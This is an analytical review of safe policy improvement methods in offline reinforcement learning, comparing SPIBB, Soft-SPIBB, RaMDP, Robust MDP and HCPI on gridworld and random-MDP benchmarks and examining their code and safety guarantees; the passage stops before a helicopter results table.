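The best evidence on Basic RL's failures comes from a 2018 workshop version of the study. The grid and the slips were the same, but the agent gained 100 points for reaching the goal and lost 10 for each collision with a wall. Laroche and colleagues recorded 12 million trajectories of the baseline and counted how often each state-action pair occurred. Some pairs occurred in every trajectory, some in about one in a million, and some never.

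This imbalance arises because the baseline chose actions by a softmax over their optimal values. The published code (*spibb_utils.py*) makes each action's probability proportional to e^Q, where Q is the action's optimal value, so an action with a value 10 points lower than another's is about 22,000 times less likely.

Basic RL is most at risk from pairs that appear exactly once. Another file, *spibb.py*, calculates how many such pairs to expect in a dataset of n trajectories:

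Σ n × d(s,a) × (1 − d(s,a))ⁿ⁻¹,

where d(s,a) is roughly the probability that a trajectory contains the pair. Each term is largest when n is about 1/d, where it reaches 37%. A pair that occurs in one trajectory in a thousand has a 9% chance of appearing exactly once in 100 trajectories, 37% in 1,000, and less than 0.1% in 10,000. By then, however, pairs that are ten times rarer have reached 37% themselves. The problem therefore moves from one group of actions to another as the dataset grows, and it goes away only when even the rarest actions have enough observations.

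In the 2018 grid, the expected number of pairs seen exactly once fell slowly as the dataset grew. But for moves aimed at a wall, the number rose to a peak at around 1,000 trajectories before it fell.

These moves are dangerous because one lucky outcome in the dataset can make them seem better than they are. When an agent in the top row, to the left of the goal, chooses "up", it hits the wall with probability 0.75 and slips to the right with probability 0.1. If the dataset contains this choice only once, and the agent happened to slip right, "up" always moves the agent right in the estimated model. Choosing "right" works only three times in four, so Basic RL chooses "up". In reality, the agent needs ten attempts on average for each slip to the right, and it hits the wall in seven or eight of them. It loses 10 points per collision, which adds up to most of the 100 points for reaching the goal.

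This can happen in four cells in the top row and four in the right-hand column, where the corresponding mistake is to choose "right". If the dataset contained each of these eight moves once, the chance of at least one such lucky slip would be 57%.

In the 2018 version, Basic RL produced better policies on average from 10 trajectories than from 1,000, which surprised Laroche and colleagues. With only 10 trajectories, most of the dangerous moves are absent from the data. Basic RL gave unseen actions a starting value of 0, and all the true values in this grid were positive, so it favored the moves that the baseline made often, which were mostly good. With 1,000 trajectories, the dangerous moves appeared in the data, but too rarely for Basic RL to estimate their values reliably.

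The final version of the grid has no wall penalty, so the same mistake only delays the agent. Taking ten moves instead of one or two still reduces the return by about a third. Laroche and colleagues conjecture that most practical applications have the same problem on some scale, because a working policy normally avoids actions its designers know to be harmful, which leaves those actions with the least data.

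### Robust MDP and its safety test

Robust MDP should avoid this error because it assumes the worst about any action with little data. On the gridworld, this led it to avoid the goal. Laroche and colleagues explain that the dataset contains a reasonable number of observations of every state in one zone of the grid, so the algorithm can predict with confidence that the agent gets a reward of 0 there. Near the goal, some states have risky transitions about which the algorithm has very little information.

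The definition of the plausible models favors the known zone even more. It allows for errors in the rewards as well as in the transition probabilities, and both margins of error grow as the number of observations falls. In the worst plausible model, a poorly known action can therefore have a negative reward, while the reward of a well-known action stays close to 0. A policy that wanders around the known zone forever can then have a better worst case than one that heads for the goal.

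The safety test would have caught this, but it also made Robust MDP return the baseline every time the dataset had fewer than 50,000 trajectories, five times the largest size in the benchmark. Laroche and colleagues tried ten values of δ between 0.05 and 1 and found little difference between them. They plotted the results for δ = 0.1 without the test.

A rough calculation shows why the test is so hard to pass. With 25 states, four actions and δ = 0.1, the usual formula for the margin of error requires about 5,000 observations of a state-action pair to reach a margin of 0.1. Even with that margin, the worst plausible model can send 5% of moves to the worst cell in the grid, which gives an eleven-move trip a 43% chance of at least one such diversion. The test compares the new policy's return in this model with the baseline's return in a model where 5% of moves go to the best cell. The optimal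 policy's true return is only 0.2 higher than the baseline's, and in the smaller datasets most of the pairs that matter have far fewer than 5,000 observations.

### RaMDP's narrow range of useful penalties

RaMDP's safety test also failed every time, and the plotted results omit RaMDP too. Its penalty for an action is κ/√N, where N is the number of times the action was observed. The theoretical formula gives a κ of about 140 on this grid, although Laroche and colleagues put it at 100. At 100, an action with 10,000 observations would lose 1 point every time the agent took it, as much as the goal is worth. Each action on an eleven-move trip would need close to 20 million observations for the penalties to total less than 0.2.

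The search for RaMDP's penalty coefficient κ covered 21 values from 0.0001 to 100. At 0.002 or below, the penalty had so little effect that the results were very close to those of Basic RL. At 0.004 or above, RaMDP avoided the goal, as Robust MDP had. Only 0.003 worked well. This value is about 33,000 times smaller than the theoretical constant, so the theory does not support the results, and a user would have had little chance of finding it without testing policies in the real environment.

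The penalty formula does not fully explain why the range is so narrow. At κ = 0.004, the penalty for an action with a single observation is 0.004. Even if the agent incurred that penalty at every step forever, the discounted total would be only 0.08, too little to outweigh a goal worth about 0.6 from the starting cell. The narrow range may be due to how actions with no observations are treated, since κ/√N is undefined for them. If so, the best κ may depend on the implementation as well as the environment.

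Laroche and colleagues suspected that the gridworld favoured RaMDP, because the same setting was much less safe on randomly generated MDPs. In the 2018 version, where they also omitted the test, RaMDP stayed in the middle of the grid, away from the walls and the goal.

### HCPI with 10% confidence

Laroche and colleagues tried three ways of calculating HCPI's estimates. Two were forms of importance sampling, and the third, the doubly robust method, combines importance sampling with an estimated model to reduce noise. All three performed about equally well on the gridworld.

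The confidence level mattered more. HCPI's bound is supposed to hold with probability 1 − δ, and the researchers tested δ from 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Average performance was best at δ = 1, or zero confidence, but this setting was very unsafe on small datasets. They chose δ = 0.9, or 10% confidence, as the best compromise.

The paper's formula for the lower bound subtracts a multiple of the standard error from the estimated return, using a multiple from Student's t-distribution. For a large sample, the multiple is about 1.6 at δ = 0.05. At δ = 0.9, which is only 10% confidence, it is about −1.3, so the "lower bound" is above the estimate. If the code follows this formula, HCPI gives candidate policies higher scores when their returns are more uncertain.

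### Why SPIBB did better

SPIBB also needed a count threshold far from the one its theory calls for, but it was much less sensitive to the exact value than RaMDP was. In the 2018 version, Laroche and colleagues tried eight thresholds between 5 and 1,000 and got their best results with N∧ = 5. They did at least 25,000 runs for each combination of threshold and dataset size. The threshold had little effect on safety, and higher values mainly made SPIBB copy the baseline more often and improve more slowly.

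Even a threshold of 5 prevents most of the errors that ruin Basic RL. For the agent in the top row, SPIBB does not use the estimate for "up" until the dataset contains five observations of that action. Until then, "up" can have at most the tiny probability that the baseline gave it. With five observations, "up" would look better than "right" only if it had slipped in the favorable direction about four times out of five, which has a probability of about 1 in 2,000. With one observation, the probability was 1 in 10.

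Avoiding these errors improves the average as well as the worst case. In most of the settings Laroche and colleagues tested in 2018, SPIBB's worst 1% of runs were better than Basic RL's average run. SPIBB's worst 1% were still about 5 points below the baseline, on a scale where the goal is worth 100. Laroche and colleagues attributed this gap to noise in the evaluation rather than to bad policies. That is plausible, because the worst 1% of noisy scores include runs whose scores were lowered by noise.

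Π≤b-SPIBB improved faster than Π_b-SPIBB because it can drop rare actions. When the baseline is good and collected the data, its rare actions are mostly mistakes or exploration, so dropping them on weak evidence is usually right. Laroche and colleagues suggest that Π_b-SPIBB could be preferable when the policy will collect more data for another update, because it keeps trying actions that little is known about.

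The 2018 version included a variant called Π₀-SPIBB, which gives every bootstrapped action a probability of zero unless all the actions in a state are bootstrapped. This may be sensible if rare actions are mostly bad. To test it, Laroche and colleagues used a baseline that tended to walk along the walls, where slips are costly. The optimal policy moves away from the walls, so some of the best actions were rare in the data. At higher thresholds, Π₀-SPIBB eliminated these actions over a range of dataset sizes, and its average and worst-case performance dropped sharply. It was also unsafe on very small datasets. Π≤b-SPIBB avoided this problem even though it can drop rare actions too. It drops one only when another action has a higher estimated value, whereas Π₀-SPIBB ignores the estimates of rare actions.

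An early version of the paper also included two algorithms that used the baseline's value instead of its probabilities. They replaced the value of a rarely seen action with the average return that had followed it in the data. Both were unsafe on small datasets, because an average of one or two returns is little better than the model estimate it replaces. One had a safety proof, but it assumed a minimum number of observations for every state-action pair.

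### Data from a random policy

In all these tests, the data came from the baseline policy. Laroche and colleagues then repeated the gridworld experiment with data from a policy that chose each of the four actions with equal probability. The algorithms still had to improve on the same baseline, and SPIBB fell back on it as before.

Basic RL was now safe with as few as 100 trajectories, although it had remained unsafe with far larger datasets from the baseline. This is because a uniform policy has no rare actions, only cells that it visits less often, and even those get a reasonable amount of data. A random walker in one of the two cells next to the goal enters the goal on a quarter of its moves, so on average it visits these cells four times for every trajectory that reaches the goal. Each of the eight actions there is therefore observed about 50 times in 100 trajectories. The true figure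 may be lower, because a random walk across this grid takes about 107 moves on average and the default setting in *spibb_utils.py* ends a trajectory after 50. Still, single lucky observations are no longer a serious problem.

However, a company or hospital is unlikely to have such data, because collecting it means acting at random, which SPI is supposed to avoid.

When a random policy generated the data, SPIBB lost some of its advantage and was not fully safe with a threshold of 10 or less and 20 or fewer trajectories. The safety proof for Π_b-SPIBB does not cover this case because it requires that the baseline generated the data. The proof relies on the dataset containing whole stretches of the baseline's behaviour, and a random policy will rarely make the same series of moves.

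The count threshold also protects less when a random policy collects the data. When the baseline collects it, the actions the baseline takes most often pass the threshold first. If the baseline is reasonably good, SPIBB can do only limited harm by choosing the wrong one. Under a random policy, bad actions pass the threshold as quickly as good ones, and SPIBB has to tell them apart from perhaps ten observations each. With 20 trajectories that all reach the goal, each action in the cells next to the goal also has about ten observations.

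The ranking of the two variants also reversed, with Π_b-SPIBB now ahead of Π≤b-SPIBB, probably because a low count no longer means that the baseline rarely takes the action. Suppose the baseline moves right with probability 0.8 in some cell, but the random policy tried that move only three times there, with poor results each time. Π≤b-SPIBB can transfer the entire 0.8 to another action because of those three observations, while Π_b-SPIBB must keep it at 0.8. If the baseline had collected the data, a move it makes 80% of the time would have a low count only in a cell it seldom visits, where a mistake affects few episodes.

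## Random MDPs and the effect of baseline quality

An algorithm can outperform the others on a single gridworld by chance, so Laroche and colleagues added a second benchmark that used a new random environment in every run. They also varied the baseline from barely better than random to nearly optimal. The ranking of the algorithms depended heavily on the baseline's quality.

### How the generator builds an environment

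The published generator, *garnets.py*, builds an environment with four actions in three steps:

1. For each state and action, it picks four different states at random as the possible successors. It cuts the interval from 0 to 1 at three random points and uses the lengths of the four pieces as the transition probabilities.
2. It fixes the starting state and tries every other state as the goal. For each candidate, it calculates the optimal policy's return from the start, with γ = 0.95 and a reward of 1 for entering the goal.
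3. It keeps the candidate with the lowest optimal return, which is the state that is hardest to reach. It skips candidates with an optimal return of 0.95⁵⁰ (about 0.08) or less, because these are practically out of reach.

All other rewards are 0, and the episode ends at the goal. Actions are less predictable than on the gridworld, where a move went in the chosen direction 75% of the time. Here the most likely of the four successors has an average probability of 0.52, and the least likely 0.06. There are also no walls or corners, so a bad action usually just sends the agent to another state, from which it can try again. The optimal return averaged about 0.6, as on the gridworld, and varied surprisingly little between environments.

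The 2019 paper gives the number of states as 50 in the main text but 25 in the appendix. 50 is more likely, because Nadjahi and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2019 paper, state that both studies used 50 states. Their script, *soft_randomMDPs_main.py*, also sets the number to 50. The difference may not matter much, since Laroche and colleagues tried several sizes in preliminary tests and found little sensitivity to size.

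### How to make a baseline of a chosen quality

The quality η fixes the baseline's return between that of the uniform random policy, π̃, and that of the optimal policy:

ρ(π_b, M*) = η ρ(π*, M*) + (1 − η) ρ(π̃, M*).

Many different policies have the same return, so the generator needs a rule for choosing one. It starts from the optimal policy and makes it worse in two stages.

The generator first softens the optimal policy by replacing it with a softmax over the optimal action values, as in the gridworld baseline. It adds randomness until the return has fallen halfway from the optimum to the target. The softened policy therefore has a quality of 0.95 for η = 0.9 and 0.55 for η = 0.1.

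The second stage is randomisation. According to the paper, the generator repeatedly picks a random state and moves 0.1 of probability from the best action to another random action, until the return reaches the target. The code differs slightly, multiplying the best action's probability by 0.9 and then rescaling all four probabilities to sum to 1.

For example, suppose a state's action probabilities are 0.7, 0.2, 0.09 and 0.01, from best to worst. The paper's rule could move 0.1 to the worst action, raising its probability to 0.11. The code's rule raises it only to about 0.011. This rule keeps the relative frequencies of the three inferior actions, so the worst action stays the rarest. If the code produced the published results, these baselines had more very rare actions than the paper's description implies, and very rare actions are the main danger for Basic RL.

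Laroche and colleagues used nine values of η, from 0.1 to 0.9, and eight dataset sizes, from 10 to 2,000 trajectories. They had also tried other ways of constructing the baseline and found the results moderately sensitive to the choice.

### Weak baselines favour Basic RL

With η = 0.1, Basic RL and RaMDP had the best results on average and in the worst runs. SPIBB was too conservative on small datasets.

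A rough calculation shows why SPIBB made little progress. If the uniform policy has a return of 0.2 and the optimal policy 0.6, a baseline with η = 0.1 has a return of 0.24, which corresponds to reaching the goal on about the 29th move. Ten such trajectories contain about 290 decisions. With 50 states and four actions there are 200 state-action pairs, so each pair has fewer than 1.5 observations on average. With a count threshold of 10, SPIBB has to copy the baseline almost everywhere, and the baseline is hardly better than acting at random. Raising the average to 10 observations would take about 70 trajectories.

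Basic RL still uses these estimates from limited data, but its mistakes matter less because the baseline is so weak. A policy halfway between random and optimal would greatly improve on this baseline but fall far short of one with quality 0.9.

A weak baseline also collects more useful data. It spreads its choices more evenly over the actions, so fewer actions have only one or two observations. Its trajectories are also longer. In the same example, a baseline with η = 0.9 reaches the goal in about twelve moves, less than half as many as the weak baseline takes. Because the benchmark measures dataset size in trajectories, 100 trajectories from a weak baseline contain considerably more data.

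In the random MDPs, η changes both how hard the baseline is to beat and how good the data are, so these experiments cannot separate the two effects. In the gridworld experiment with randomly collected data, the baseline to beat stayed the same, and better coverage alone removed most of the danger for Basic RL. Laroche and colleagues did not test the opposite case, with a weak baseline to beat and data from a strong one.

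### Strong baselines favour SPIBB

The ranking was very different at η = 0.9. Laroche and colleagues judged only the SPIBB variants safe by 1%-CVaR.

Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) repeated this setting in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, with 250,000 runs and a count threshold of 7. Basic RL and RaMDP had fairly high average scores, but their worst results were poor. Simão and colleagues measured these with the 1%-quantile, the score that separates the worst 1% of runs from the rest, instead of the 1%-CVaR. If the 1%-quantile is below the baseline, at least 1% of the policies were worse than the baseline, whereas a low CVaR could be due to a few very bad runs. The quantiles for Basic RL and RaMDP were far below even an imperfect copy of the baseline reconstructed from the data, so failures were not limited to a few unusual datasets.

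Simão and colleagues say their results at η = 0.1 were similar but omit them for lack of space. This seems to conflict with the earlier benchmark, where Basic RL led at η = 0.1. They may mean only that reconstructing the baseline made little difference there too, since their main question was whether it would.

### RaMDP's penalty and the value of the goal

With its penalty coefficient κ set to 0.003 as before, RaMDP was much less safe on random MDPs than on the gridworld. Nadjahi and colleagues used a version of the benchmark with a second goal to plot a heatmap of RaMDP's results by baseline quality η and dataset size. Its worst runs fell below the baseline when η was high and the dataset was small.

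The script for that study may also explain why κ has such a narrow useful range. It starts every count N at 0.00001 to avoid dividing by zero in the penalty κ/√N, so with κ = 0.003, an action with no observations has a penalty of 0.003/√0.00001, or about 0.95.

All four actions at the goal also get the full penalty of 0.95, because episodes end there and the data never contain an action taken from it. The generator marks the goal as terminal only by removing the transitions out of it, which does not cancel the penalty. RaMDP therefore appears to plan as if reaching the goal gave a reward of 1 and then a loss of 0.95 one step later, which makes the goal worth only about 0.10 after discounting.

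| κ | Apparent value of entering the goal | Penalty for a single observation, as a share of that value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.70 | 0.1% |
| 0.002 | 0.40 | 0.5% |
| 0.003 | 0.10 | 3% |
| 0.004 | −0.20 | The goal is not worth entering |

The apparent value reaches zero at κ ≈ 0.0033, which agrees well with the experiments. On the gridworld, RaMDP worked only at κ = 0.003, and on random MDPs, Nadjahi and colleagues found that its policy no longer headed for the goal when κ was 0.0035 or higher. If the 2019 experiments treated empty counts in the same way, the narrow range of κ is mostly a side effect of using 0.00001 as the placeholder, and a different placeholder would have moved it.

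It would also explain why RaMDP was not safer. At the best available setting, an action with one observation loses only about 3% of the goal's apparent value, which is too little to rule out an action that reached the goal by luck the only time the baseline tried it. A higher κ would penalise such actions more, but RaMDP would then avoid the goal entirely. The benchmark may therefore understate how well a reward penalty could work if it were implemented more carefully.

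A similar doubt applies to Robust MDP, which often avoided the goal on random MDPs, as it had on the gridworld. The script gives it state 24 as the terminal state. That is correct for the gridworld, whose 25 cells are numbered 0 to 24, but the goal of a random MDP can be any state except the starting one. If Robust MDP uses this number in its planning, the error could have caused some of its poor results on random MDPs.

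### The count threshold matters more here

SPIBB's count threshold N∧ had little effect on safety on the gridworld, but on random MDPs, thresholds that improved average performance reduced safety. A low threshold lets the algorithm change more of the policy, but on weaker evidence. Nadjahi and colleagues found this trade-off when they searched over thresholds for both Π_b-SPIBB and Π≤b-SPIBB on the original, single-goal version of the benchmark, and they chose N∧ = 10 as the best compromise.

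The two benchmarks probably give different results because they allow different kinds of mistakes. On the gridworld, five observations were nearly always enough to expose the worst errors. In a random MDP, an agent often has to choose between actions of similar value, which takes more data. If an action's true probability of reaching a good state is 0.25, the standard error of the estimate is 0.19 with 5 observations, 0.14 with 10 and 0.05 with 70. Even an action that passes a threshold of 10 observations can easily look considerably better than it is.

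Π_b-SPIBB and Π≤b-SPIBB can both choose wrongly among the actions that pass the threshold, but Π≤b-SPIBB can also wrongly drop an action that does not pass it. A higher threshold reduces the first kind of error but does not prevent the second, because Π≤b-SPIBB may drop an action after one bad outcome at any threshold.

### Why a strong baseline is hard to improve

The most obvious reason is that a better baseline leaves less to gain. If the uniform policy has a return of 0.2 and the optimal policy 0.6, a baseline of quality 0.1 can be improved by up to 0.36, but one of quality 0.9 by only 0.04. At quality 0.9, an algorithm that makes a few good changes and one bad one can easily end up worse than the baseline.

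The remaining improvements are also hard to find. Half of the baseline's shortfall comes from the softening stage, which mostly gives probability to actions nearly as good as the best one, so an algorithm has to tell close alternatives apart in many states to recover it. The other half comes from the randomisation stage and is probably easier to recover where the best action still appears often enough in the data to be estimated reliably.

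As on the gridworld, the actions that a strong baseline rarely takes are usually bad, so Basic RL usually makes a mistake when it picks one because of a single lucky outcome. This is less true of a weak baseline, because its softmax is flatter and the randomisation stage has reduced the probability of many of the best actions.

SPIBB benefits from this pattern because it copies the baseline for state-action pairs with low counts. This is sensible when the baseline's choices contain a lot of information about which actions are good. A near-random policy contains very little, so copying it wastes any information in the data.

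### Is a score of −0.5 still safe?

A policy with a normalised score of s has a quality of

η + s(1 − η).

At η = 0.9, a score of −0.5 therefore means a quality of 0.85, which Laroche and colleagues still consider a good performance.

In the running example, the return falls from 0.56 to 0.54, which amounts to reaching the goal less than one move later. But this reading of −0.5 only works for strong baselines:

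| Baseline quality η | Baseline's return | Return at a score of −0.5 | Score of a policy with quality 0.5 | Lowest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.44 | −0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 | −2 |
| 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.54 | −4 | −14 |

At η = 0.1, a score of −0.5 would mean a policy much worse than acting at random, and a loss nine times as large as the same score at η = 0.9. A weak baseline also limits how low the score can go, because the return cannot fall below 0. Curves for different values of η can therefore be compared by where they cross the baseline, but not by how far they fall below it.

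Whether −0.5 counts as safe depends on the tolerance ζ in the SPI guarantee. With ζ = 0, any negative score is a failure. With ζ = 0.05, a policy could score as low as −1.25 at η = 0.9, or about −0.14 at η = 0.1, and still satisfy the requirement. Laroche and colleagues did not fix a tolerance for these experiments, and they set the count threshold by hand instead of deriving it from ζ and δ. Their heatmaps show everything below the baseline in red, which corresponds to the strict standard of ζ = 0, whereas the remark about −0.5 is based on an approximate standard.

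The approximate standard is reasonable because the theorem for Π_b-SPIBB guarantees only approximate improvement, but the same standard has to apply to every algorithm. If a score of −0.5 is acceptable for SPIBB at η = 0.9, it is also acceptable for RaMDP and Basic RL, and a fair comparison would count how many of each algorithm's policies scored below −0.5.

An average of −0.5 over the worst runs can also include much worse policies. If 95% of the policies in the worst 1% of runs exactly match the baseline and the other 5% score −10, the 1%-CVaR is −0.5. At η = 0.9, a score of −10 means a quality of −0.1, which is worse than choosing actions at random. With 100,000 runs, 50 policies would be that bad.

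## Soft-SPIBB on random MDPs, with known and estimated baselines

On random MDPs, SPIBB was safe with strong baselines but too cautious with weak ones. Nadjahi and colleagues tested whether Soft-SPIBB, which replaces the count threshold with an error budget ε, could improve on the baseline faster while staying safe. They kept the generator, the nine baseline qualities, the eight dataset sizes and the 100,000 runs, but changed the environment after building the baseline.

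### The second goal

Once the baseline is ready, the experimenters add a second goal to the environment by picking a state at random and making it terminal, with a reward of 1. The baseline then collects its data in this changed environment. The first goal was the hardest state to reach, so the second is always easier to reach.

Nadjahi and colleagues added the second goal to show that Soft-SPIBB is less conservative than SPIBB. Scholl (2021), who reran the benchmark in the master's thesis *Evaluation of Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, gives another reason. The generator builds the baseline from the optimal policy, so an algorithm that took the most frequent action in each state might come close to the optimum without using the rewards. The second goal removes this shortcut because it plays no part in building the baseline. Scholl also tried giving the extra state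 a reward of −1 and got very similar results.

We can roughly estimate how much room for improvement the second goal adds. Suppose that each move has a 1 in 50 chance of landing on the second goal, whatever the policy. In the running example, the uniform policy had a return of 0.2, the baseline 0.56 and the optimal policy 0.6. With the second goal, the uniform policy's return would rise to about 0.40 and the baseline's to about 0.63. A policy that headed for the nearer goal would do better. If its return reached 0.75, the room for improvement over the baseline would grow from 0.04 to 0.12. The baseline's quality, which was η = 0.9 in the original environment, would then be only about 0.67 in the new one.

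On the same assumptions, about a quarter of the baseline's trajectories would end at the second goal, so a dataset of only ten trajectories would usually include at least one of them. But the ten would contain only about 125 decisions, spread over 200 state-action pairs, so almost none of the actions that lead to the second goal would reach SPIBB's threshold of 10 observations. The modified benchmark therefore favors algorithms that act on only a few observations.

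### Results with a strong baseline

At η = 0.9, Basic RL and RaMDP had the highest mean performance, but both were unsafe in the worst 1% of runs. On the single-goal version, Laroche and colleagues had found the highest means for Π≤b-SPIBB, RaMDP and Π_b-SPIBB, with Basic RL close behind. Basic RL probably ranked higher here because of the second goal. When there is more to gain, an algorithm that uses every estimate finds more real improvements to offset its mistakes.

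Approx-Soft-SPIBB, with ε = 2, beat both SPIBB variants in mean performance and in 1%-CVaR. Robust MDP and HCPI did poorly again.

To see what a budget of 2 allows, take the error function e_Q with δ = 1, the setting that Scholl used, following the original study. With 50 states and four actions, the error of an action with N observations is then 3.46/√N. In Scholl's version of the pseudo-code, a single transfer of probability can spend at most half of the remaining budget on the action that receives it. The first transfer in a state can therefore move this much:

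| Observations of the receiving action | Largest first transfer, ε = 2 | Largest first transfer, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 192 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With ε = 2, Soft-SPIBB needs about 12 observations of an action before it can give that action all the probability in a state, close to the threshold of 10 that Nadjahi and colleagues used for SPIBB. Below its threshold, SPIBB cannot raise an action's probability at all, while Soft-SPIBB can raise it part of the way. This probably explains much of the gain in mean performance.

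The reason Soft-SPIBB should also be safer is less obvious, but it likely lies partly in how the algorithm chooses among the actions that both algorithms may use. Suppose one action has an estimated value of 0.50 from 10 observations, another has 0.48 from 100, and the action to be replaced has 0.30. SPIBB takes the first because it has the highest estimate. Approx-Soft-SPIBB favors the second because it divides each action's gain over the replaced action by the action's error. The second action's error is about a third of the first's, so its ratio is almost three times as high, even though its estimated value is 0.02 lower.

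However, the comparison with SPIBB depends on the threshold, N∧. Nadjahi and colleagues tuned N∧ on the single-goal version, where there was less to gain from taking risks, but they appear to have searched for ε on the version with two goals. One of their reasons for choosing N∧ = 10 was that Soft-SPIBB then beats SPIBB on both measures. The results show that Soft-SPIBB was better than SPIBB at N∧ = 10, which is weaker evidence than a win at every threshold.

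Exact-Soft-SPIBB had a slightly higher mean than the approximate version and a slightly worse 1%-CVaR. This is plausible because the exact solution maximizes the estimated value within the budget, and some of the estimates are too high. Nadjahi and colleagues decided that the difference did not justify the extra computation and dropped the exact version from the rest of their analysis.

### One improvement step or many

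Nadjahi and colleagues also tested versions of Soft-SPIBB that stop after one improvement step. They believed their stronger theorem covered only these versions, which should therefore have been safer if the theorem mattered in practice.

One-step Approx-Soft-SPIBB was no safer than the full algorithm, and on larger datasets it fell short of the optimal policy. The one-step algorithm values each action by the return expected if the agent follows the baseline afterwards. Suppose an action leads to a state next to the second goal, where one move is certain to reach it. The baseline makes that move 5% of the time and otherwise gets a return of 0.5, so the state is worth only 0.525 under the baseline. The state is worth 1 once the policy there changes to always make that move, but the one-step algorithm stops before using the new value. More data do not help, because 0.525 is the correct value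 under the baseline.

Scholl's rerun was even less favourable to the one-step version, which has the better theoretical support. At η = 0.9, it had the worst results in the SPIBB family, as the only member whose 1%-CVaR did not exceed the baseline at any dataset size. Scholl had modified it to use observed average returns, as in Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB.

### The worst 0.1% of runs

Nadjahi and colleagues also plotted a stricter measure, the 0.1%-CVaR (the mean of the worst 100 runs out of 100,000), for every combination of baseline quality and dataset size. Approx-Soft-SPIBB with ε = 2 did much better than RaMDP. It was unsafe only at η = 0.9 with fewer than 20 trajectories, and then only slightly.

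The only dataset size below 20 was 10, so the failure occurred in only one of the 72 combinations. In each of the other 71, fewer than 0.1% of the policies can have been worse than the baseline. This is a strong result for an algorithm that can assign more than a quarter of the probability in a state to an action observed there only once. However, it is an average over random environments, and the failure rate in a particular environment could be much higher.

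### Choosing the budget

Because a safe setting is of limited use if it is hard to find, Nadjahi and colleagues plotted the results for a range of values of ε and of RaMDP's penalty coefficient κ, with η = 0.9. They used the 1%-CVaR because RaMDP's 0.1%-CVaR was below the baseline almost everywhere.

RaMDP had a sharp cut-off at κ = 0.0035, only 17% above the 0.003 that Laroche and colleagues had used, whereas Approx-Soft-SPIBB changed gradually with ε. Its best values of ε lay between 0.5 and 2, depending on how much safety the user wanted to trade for performance. Because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, this range covers a large difference in the data required. In the table above, an action needs 12 observations to receive all the probability at ε = 2 and 192 at ε = 0.5, 16 times as many.

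The value of 2 is at the less cautious end of the range. When Scholl tuned Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, which has the same budget and one additional constraint, values of 2 and 5 too often produced policies worse than the baseline with 10 and 20 trajectories, so Scholl chose 1.

### Running time

Speed matters in these experiments because 100,000 runs with 72 combinations each require 7.2 million datasets, and every algorithm has to process all of them. Nadjahi and colleagues report that the full results took 24 hours on 100 processors.

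They timed the algorithms on the gridworld with different numbers of actions. Approx-Soft-SPIBB took about twice as long as Basic RL and was faster than Π_b-SPIBB. Exact-Soft-SPIBB was much slower, and its running time grew linearly with the number of actions. It has to solve a separate linear program for every state in every improvement step, and with four actions each program has 13 constraints. Scholl found that Exact-Soft-SPIBB took about ten times as long as the other algorithms.

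Some of this may be due to the software. According to the paper, the programs are solved with the simplex algorithm, but Scholl found that the code called SciPy's default solver, which was an interior-point method. Nadjahi and colleagues did not time RaMDP, Robust MDP or HCPI because they did not consider their implementations optimal.

### Estimating the baseline from the data

All of the SPIBB algorithms need the baseline's action probabilities, and often nobody has them. A hospital may have records of what its doctors observed and did, but no formula for how they decided. Simão and colleagues tested whether SPIBB still works if the baseline is estimated from the same data:

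π̂_b(a|s) = N(s,a)/N(s),

where N(s) is the number of decisions recorded in state s. If the data contain no decisions in a state, all actions there get the same probability. The formula assumes that the choice of action depends only on the recorded state. That is true of the benchmark's baselines by construction, but a doctor may also react to things that nobody wrote down.

The estimate adds a term to the guarantee. If an algorithm loses at most ζ with the true baseline, with probability 1 − δ, then with the estimated one it loses at most

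ζ + (2R_max/(1−γ)) × √( (3|S||A| + 4 log(1/δ′)) / (2N) ),

with probability 1 − δ − 2δ′. Here N is the number of trajectories. The number of individual decisions does not appear, because decisions within one trajectory depend on each other. No choice of threshold or budget can reduce the new term. If one could, a user could take an empty dataset, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it, and get a guarantee of near-optimal performance. With the benchmark's 50 states and four actions, γ = 0.95 and δ′ = 0.05, the term is about 16 for 2,000 trajectories, although no return can exceed 1. Whether the method is safe in practice is therefore a question for experiments.

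Simão and colleagues tested SPIBB and Approx-Soft-SPIBB with both the true and the estimated baseline in 250,000 runs on single-goal random MDPs, using datasets of 10 to 2,000 trajectories. They set N∧ = 7 and ε = 0.5, as a search with the estimated baseline had given no reason to choose other values. They again measured safety by the 1%-quantile.

At η = 0.9, the estimated baseline on its own had a slightly lower mean than the true one on small datasets and soon caught up. Its 1%-quantile was much lower when there were few trajectories. The results for the algorithms that used it were as follows:

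| Dataset | Mean, compared with using the true baseline | 1%-quantile |
|---|---|---|
| Very small | Slightly higher | Lower, and close to that of the estimated baseline itself |
| About 100 trajectories | Slightly higher | Close to the result with the true baseline |

Safety is lost on small datasets because the estimated baseline is crude. A strong baseline needs about twelve moves to reach the goal, so ten trajectories contain about 120 decisions, or 2.4 per state. Two visits to a state can only give estimated probabilities of 0, 0.5 or 1. Hardly any action has been observed seven times, so SPIBB mostly returns this estimate unchanged. With 100 trajectories there are about 24 decisions per state, and the standard error when estimating a probability of 0.5 falls to about 0.1.

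The slightly higher mean surprised Simão and colleagues. They suggest that errors in the estimate help more than they hurt, because the algorithm can avoid states where the estimated baseline is worse than the true one. For example, suppose the baseline chooses evenly between two actions worth 0.8 and 0.4 in some state. The state is then worth 0.6, and suppose a route around it is also worth 0.6. If the estimate gives the better action a probability of 0.7, the state is worth 0.68 and the algorithm goes there. If it gives 0.3, the state is worth 0.52 and the algorithm takes the other route. The average over the two cases is 0.64, compared with 0.6 for the true baseline. This works only if the data are good enough for the algorithm to distinguish the two cases.

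Simão (2023), in *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning*, gives the results at η = 0.1 that the paper had left out, and they agree with the earlier benchmark. All the algorithms, including Basic RL and RaMDP, reliably improved on the weak baseline. On small datasets, the 1%-quantile was lower with the estimated baseline than with the true one, as at η = 0.9, but the difference was small. The same was true of SPIBB.

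For a continuous task, the simulated helicopter, Simão and colleagues also counted how many policies beat the baseline. States there almost never repeat, so they trained a neural network to imitate the baseline. The true baseline had an average return of 2.27, and they used 1,000 datasets for each algorithm:

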